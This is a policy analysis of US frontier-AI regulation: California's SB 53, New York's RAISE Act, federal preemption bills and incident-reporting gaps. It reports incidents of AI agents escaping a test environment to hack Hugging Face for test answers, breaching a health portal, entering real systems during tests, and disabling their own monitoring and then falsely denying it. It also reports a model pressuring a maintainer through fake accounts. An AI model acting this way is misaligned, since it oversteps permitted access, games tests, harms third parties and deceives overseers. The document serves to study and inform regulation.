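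Nobody outside the talks can tell which of the order's reports the final text would restore. Officials could make little use of a power to block a release unless they learned about the model beforehand, so the text would probably need to require some form of disclosure or testing before release. The senators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

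### The attempts to stop state laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by listing the kinds it forbids. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law, if a company could not obey both or if the state law would obstruct the federal one.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill would not have replaced those laws with federal duties for frontier developers. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcement. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes the June 2026 draft as a narrower approach that revives the same dispute.

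Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws within 90 days, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

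The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Less than a year earlier, Trump had revoked the 2023 order and its federal reporting duties.

The Attorney General created the task force in January 2026. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline, which also delayed the FCC. The FCC's 90 days were to start once Commerce published its list. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order.

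On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating model development, which it described as inherently interstate. States would still be free to protect children and to decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and proposed no reporting duties for frontier developers.

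The two House bills adopt the idea that states should not regulate model development, but they would give the public federal duties in exchange.

### What the House bills would do to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

The June draft would stop states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document in which Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

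The wording may override less state law than the sponsors intend. It spares state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, and many incidents will happen afterward. California could argue that it may still require transparency and incident reports, and that the wording blocks only its requirements for frameworks and internal-use summaries.

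The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for that argument. It would bar states from imposing obligations on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. These are the main subjects of all three state laws. The ban would apply to developers of any AI model, so a state could not fill a gap by covering models below 10^26 operations. It also has no expiry date.

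The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws would probably survive, because they concern how a company treats its employees, which is not among the three subjects. States could probably also keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those against consumer fraud.

The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" substantive obligations, and the word "new" could cause a dispute. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they date from January 2026. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would leave the ban on enforcement with almost nothing to apply to, but the sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by deleting the word.

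The timetable is a bigger problem. Suppose the President signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027. The preemption section has no delayed start, so the states would lose their powers that day. The federal duties would begin as follows:

- transparency reports apparently at once, because the bill sets no later date;
- incident reports once the Under Secretary had set up a way to receive them, by 28 August 2027;
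- frameworks and annual audits by 1 March 2028;
- assessments of very large developers a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first available assessor, whenever that might be.

For up to a year, then, a large developer could break a promise in its published framework and no state or federal official could fine it under these laws. The June draft has the same gap, which would last for one of the three years the scheme is in force, because frameworks would not be due until the first year ends. Congress could close the gap in either text by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

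### Has anyone challenged a frontier law in court?

No company, trade group or federal agency is known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block that law at the end of December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. A developer could make similar claims against a requirement to publish transparency reports, though the frontier laws, unlike AB 2013, allow companies to redact trade secrets.

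Companies have had little reason to sue. The frontier laws mostly require what leading developers already did, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. The New York and Illinois laws also do not take effect until January. The Justice Department's restraint is harder to explain, since the December 2025 order encouraged it to sue. The department has not given a reason, but it may have seen easier targets elsewhere or preferred to wait for Congress.

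### When obeying a federal rule satisfies state law

The states prepared for a federal law by writing clauses that let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. Under these clauses, as Morrison Foerster describes them, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal rule. The state treats the developer as complying with state law for as long as it complies with the federal rule, and breaking the federal rule violates state law.

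California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reports. Illinois also accepts one for frameworks and audits. No state accepts one for its transparency reports.

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's incident rule but removed the preemption section. Cal OES could designate the federal rule, because its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days and its definition of an incident is broader. A large developer files its declaration. In May its engineers lose control of a model in a way that injures someone. On 4 May they have enough facts to know this has happened, and the company tells the Commerce Department on 14 May.

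A report after ten days would meet California's own deadline but miss the federal one by a week. Because the company chose the federal rule, the delay would also violate California law, and California could fine it up to $1 million on top of the federal fine. A company would still have good reason to file the declaration, since it could then send one report instead of several, but it would have to meet the stricter deadline everywhere.

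Under the June draft, however, the developer would still have to send New York its own report within 72 hours. The draft's 15-day deadline matches California's but is five times as long as New York's, so DFS could hardly call it equivalent.

Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses also make courts less likely to find implied preemption, because a state that accepts federal compliance creates fewer conflicts with federal law. The clauses would not protect a state law from an express ban like the one in the FRONTIER Act. They have not applied so far, because there is no mandatory federal incident rule for frontier developers to designate.

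### One national rule, or state law until Congress acts?

Supporters of preemption usually object to a patchwork of state laws. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards with fifty sets of state rules. For frontier developers the patchwork is still mostly hypothetical, because the three state laws share most of their text. But each legislature can amend its own definitions, and a company trains a model once for the whole country. If New York lowered its compute threshold and Illinois added a capability test, the strictest state would in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there.

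A better argument for federal law does not depend on a patchwork of state laws. Federal officials, unlike Cal OES, can compare a developer's report with classified intelligence, pass details of a dangerous test to government weapons experts, and restrict a model nationwide. Trahan's office makes a version of this point, claiming that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards can be "better implemented at the federal level".

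That argument supports a federal law, but not necessarily one that preempts the states. Congress often sets a minimum and lets states go further. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and keep states from responding to new harms. Recent history supports his concern. Congress has debated AI for years without setting any duties for frontier developers, and a President ended the only federal reporting scheme on his first day in office. If Congress preempted state law and Commerce then neglected its new duties, the states could not write better rules themselves.

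The sponsors have partly addressed this objection. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers themselves, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. But the states could not change what the reports must contain or which models they cover.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, proposed a useful test in the same article: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act would nearly meet this test once all its duties were in force. It would require more than any state law on stolen weights, redacted text and outside assessment, and the main loss would be the states' broader rules on false statements. It would fail the test in its first year, because state duties would end before the federal ones began. It could also fail later if the most dangerous models fell below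 a threshold that neither Commerce nor the states could lower. The June draft does better than the Act on whistleblowers but worse on incident deadlines, and its expiry date would at least force Congress to revisit the issue.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is close to passing. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and neither is known to have voted on it.

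In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. At the end of September, he and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any session to amend and vote on the bill would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican whose own bill would require a company-controlled "kill switch", thought even that was unlikely (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

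Democrats won both chambers in November and take control when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. All pending bills expire then, including H.R. 9925 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will chair the committees that decide which bills get a vote, so Cruz will lose control over the Senate text.

The change does not clearly favor either side on preemption. Many House Democrats disliked the June draft, but Trahan and two other Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption has no end date. A new bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump wants to limit state laws and many Democrats want federal safety duties, so a compromise might well include both. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress can begin work on a bill.

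## Have the state laws filled the federal gap in practice?

Only California's law, SB 53, has a record to judge. In its eleven months in force, it has worked much better at getting safety frameworks published than at getting break-ins by AI agents reported. The best-known developers have published the frameworks it requires. AI agents have broken into several outside organizations' computer systems in that time, but state officials decided that the most serious known break-in did not have to be reported, and the public learned of it because the developer announced it.

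### The public record so far

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated frameworks. California does not require developers to register, and companies need not disclose their training compute, so if another company has not published a framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it is ignoring the law or is below the threshold.

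Even less is known about the confidential reports. Cal OES does not appear to have said how many incident reports or internal-use summaries it has received. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an anonymized annual summary of incidents, but this does not have to cover the internal-use summaries. From the same date, the Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports.

The first summary may list very few incidents, or none. That would not prove that few serious events occurred, because most of those that became public in 2026 seem to fall outside the legal definition.

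At least one group has accused a developer of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework promised extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the promise applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a framework that the company writes itself. No fine under SB 53 is known, in this case or any other.

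The New York and Illinois laws have no track record yet. New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of 1 January, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers. The public list should show which companies consider themselves covered. Illinois's registration duty starts on the same day, but no similar announcement from the state is known.

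### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when a large group of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's later account that about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers and had reached five customer datasets. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told KQED that the incident was the first very big example of an AI system breaking out in this way.

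California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on models that deceive their developer arguably applies, since the agents got past controls meant to isolate them, though getting past a control does not necessarily involve deception.

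OpenAI did tell EU authorities about the hack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The brief adds that European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. However, the law's current definition of an incident does not exclude unreleased models. The requirement that someone be hurt seems to be a much bigger obstacle to reporting than a model's stage of development.

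### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026,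 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

News accounts describe two main claims, neither under SB 53. They are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the competition law.

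The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53 does not. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. But the competition law's fines are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. There are two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

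The suit may not succeed. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Tess Vartanian of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology said both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". Courts have usually applied public nuisance law to harms from products such as firearms and opioids. Vartanian also argued that lawsuits come too late, after the damage, and that developers need rules for testing, mandatory incident reports and outside audits.

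The complaint's most useful allegation for judging SB 53 may be that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is right, the Attorney General learned of at least 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public by investigating that one company. Cal OES may have received reports on some of these, but SB 53 probably did not require reports on most of them unless someone was hurt.

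### Did two other break-ins require a report?

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), from the trade publication Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

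California's definition has four clauses:

1. Stolen or altered weights: this does not apply, because the agent broke into someone else's system and nobody is known to have taken the model's weights.
2. A catastrophic risk that causes harm: this almost certainly does not apply. An official could argue that an agent able to break into a government health system might one day cause $1 billion in damage, but minor effects are poor evidence that such a risk has materialized.
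3. Loss of control: OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but there is no known death or injury.
4. Deception of the developer: nothing in the public accounts shows that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls.

On the known facts, OpenAI did not have to report the Medicare breach. That would become unclear if evidence emerged that the agent had hidden its actions from the company. Any required report would have gone to Cal OES. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, so the law would not by itself have ended Australia's three-month wait.

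The other case involves four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

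This case also required no report, and it is clearer than the Australian one. There were no known injuries or stolen weights, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was judging its own models, but the deception clause could apply only if an outside investigator contradicted that finding.

Every clause also applies only to frontier models, and most of this year's Claude models were trained with too little compute to qualify. If one of the models in these tests was below the threshold, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the break-in, even if it had killed someone.

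The clause is also limited because it covers only deception of the developer. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October 2026 assessment, but the clause does not cover it because the model was deceiving an outsider.

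The 2023 order might have done better with the Claude tests. It did not require developers to report accidents, but its red-team reports covered tests on much the same subject. Under the rule that BIS proposed in 2024, the agency could have asked Anthropic for the results and sent follow-up questions if the company had a model above the threshold. The government might then have learned how the tests went wrong, though perhaps months later. The Medicare breach is a less clear case, because it would have been covered only if it came out of a test.

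### How much wider should the definition be?

ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* describes SB 53 as requiring reports only when there is physical harm. This overlooks the clause on deception, which was the only one with much chance of applying to the known incidents of 2026.

The best candidate for it involves OpenAI's internal agents. In October the company disclosed that some of them had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). This happened during ordinary internal work rather than a test designed to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests would not apply. But OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" persistence with a task. A company that concludes this can also decide that the event does not show a materially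 higher catastrophic risk and so does not need to be reported.

OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could get around an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. GovAI's would go further and require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. The table applies both proposals to the year's events. It includes another Anthropic case, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In that case, a model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

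| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | Not required, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Not required on known facts | Probably | Probably |
| Claude break-ins during tests | Not required | Where they could expose confidential information | Yes |
| Visa applications | Not required | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Agents that disabled monitoring | Unclear | Probably not | Probably |

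OpenAI's wording would fix the problem that embarrassed it in July, but it would not cover agents that turn off a developer's own monitoring. Reports of those cases may be the more important warnings, because a company that cannot see what its agents are doing may not notice the next break-in. GovAI's version would cover them but would also produce many more reports. The complaint alleges 80 incidents, which suggests that a small specialist office could manage the reports, at least if a near miss meant something more serious than a user bypassing a chatbot's safeguards.

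More reports would not be enough without investigations. GovAI also recommends that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious cases, that the rules specify which data developers must preserve, and that developers plan fixes and have someone check them. It suggests testing safe harbors, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. This would address the risk that other developers decide it is safer to say less after the OpenAI case, in which Bonta used what the company had told investigators and the public as evidence against it.

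### Critics and defenders

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its criticism of SB 53 in November 2025, before the law took effect. The group objected that the law has no systematic check on compliance and sets no minimum standard. A developer could, it said, publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A developer that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under the law to reduce it, and officials would have no emergency power under the law to intervene. ARI was arguing against using SB 53 as a model for federal law, but its objections also apply to the law's use in California.

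The large companies' frameworks are often vague, but they do describe tests and safeguards, so the fear that they would be empty has not fully come true. The complaint about verification has proved more accurate. In the OpenAI case, the state had to open an investigation to learn the alleged number of incidents.

The evidence on emergency powers is less clear. The Hugging Face intrusion was over in two and a half days, while SB 53 allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report. An official with the power to shut a model down could have used it in time only if someone had alerted them on the first or second day, so an emergency power would be of little use in such a case without much faster reporting.

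Defenders of SB 53 think its limited requirements are its main merit. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argued soon after Newsom signed the law that it leaves companies room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

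AEI has a point about detailed rules. Legislators who wrote a list of required tests in 2025 might well have failed to anticipate hundreds of agents finding a way to cooperate. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California dismissed the concerns behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. A law that only requires companies to report what went wrong does not depend on anyone predicting the failure.

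That defense works only if companies have to report it. In the Hugging Face case they didn't have to, so the state did not get the kind of data Reason Foundation thought the law would provide. This is a reason to widen the definition, not to reject transparency laws in general, and a defender of SB 53 could accept it and keep the rest of their argument.

Reason Foundation also warned that requiring large developers to file quarterly summaries of internal risks, even when nothing has changed, could lead to box-ticking that obscures useful information. It expected the compute threshold to become outdated because better training methods often halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law in September 2025 would need about 5 × 10^25 by late January 2027 and would no longer be covered.

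### What implementation needs

The most detailed guidance on making SB 53 work is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report of 10 November by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They say SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies.

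Much then depends on decisions that look administrative. California has to settle which companies are covered, how detailed a framework should be, and which incident reports need attention first. Someone at Cal OES has to be able to tell whether a badly worded report describes a harmless software fault or the first sign of a model that evades monitoring.

Ziosi and the other writers also think California needs a stronger supply of organizations that can evaluate models, and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state will have to deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. They still call the law a critical first step. That verdict is sympathetic, perhaps partly because two of the writers, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the California Report. But the gaps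 they list overlap a good deal with those the critics list.

### Can a state act on what it receives?

The first difficulty is expertise. Cal OES mainly deals with emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires. It has begun to hire people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie writers. But Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI. The state is competing for a small number of specialists against companies that can pay far more.

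California has also split the work among Cal OES, the Attorney General, the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency, which will oversee outside verifiers. Each needs some technical staff, and the people who read the confidential reports cannot sue.

Suppose a developer tells Cal OES in a quarterly summary that a new internal model has become much better at avoiding monitoring. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no critical safety incident. Cal OES has no general power under SB 53 to demand the test data or order the company to pause, and the law does not expressly allow it to send the summary to the federal government. It could ask the company for a voluntary briefing.

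Classified information is a further obstacle. Some state emergency officials hold federal security clearances, but federal agencies decide what to show them. If intelligence officers knew that a foreign group was trying to steal a particular company's model, Cal OES might read that company's account of its security without knowing about the threat.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes a partial solution to the states' isolation. New York's DFS could securely pass confidential AI reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. He argues that the most serious risks may appear before a model's release, while companies run it internally with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face hack, most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off protections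 for the test.

New York is the natural place to start because its law expressly allows DFS to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. States without a frontier law would benefit most, since they receive nothing now. California would gain less because it already gets its own summaries from the same companies, though officials could compare the two versions and ask about any differences.

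Sharing the reports would also create more places where they could be stolen. A platform built to supervise financial firms may not be suitable for descriptions of a model's dangerous abilities, and DFS might have to remove the most sensitive details, which are often the most useful. The proposal would not fix a shortage of people who can interpret the reports.

The federal government has meanwhile started asking AI developers directly for incident reports. According to Hoefer, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and hacks to federal officials. The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary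 practices for handling incidents during training.

No known statute supports the task force's demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. Still, after June's export controls, a developer might hesitate to refuse. Federal officials may soon hear about more incidents than Cal OES does, and there is no known arrangement for sharing their information with the state.

### What California now wants to add

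Governor Newsom's view of the law changed over the autumn. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes to AI safety law. He asked it to consider independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, independent checks of frameworks and risk assessments, and a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models. He also wanted the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the recent cases of lost control.

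Earlier that month he had signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the Governor's office describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to use a verifier. The order sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the certification criteria and 1 December 2027 for the first step toward the registry, so certified verifiers are unlikely to start work before mid-2027.

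The agency's 85-page report appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes its recommendations, which can be compared with current law.

| Subject | SB 53 now | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
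| Outside testing | Developers describe their approach | Mandatory, during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Mostly limited to events with injury or catastrophic harm | Wider reporting |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order an immediate shutdown |
| Recursive self-improvement | Large developers assess and summarize risks from internal use | More transparency, and power to cap its development and use |

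These are close to the gaps that ARI listed a year earlier. They also revive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The critics' worry about open-source models also remains hard to answer, because a developer that has published its model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

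Testing during training would involve the state much earlier than SB 53 does. A verifier inside a laboratory would presumably know when a large run was about to begin, which is closer to the 2023 order's advance notice than anything in current state law. But the published recommendations do not include a duty to tell the state about planned runs or to report computing clusters.

The cap on self-improvement would be the hardest to write. Developers already use AI for a large share of their programming and research, so a legislature would have to decide how much automation to allow, and an official would need a way to measure it inside the company.

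None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passes. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

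Newsom would like a special session, which could bring new rules into force sooner. The new legislature is sworn in on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has called the report a starting point and said he wants the law to include standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".
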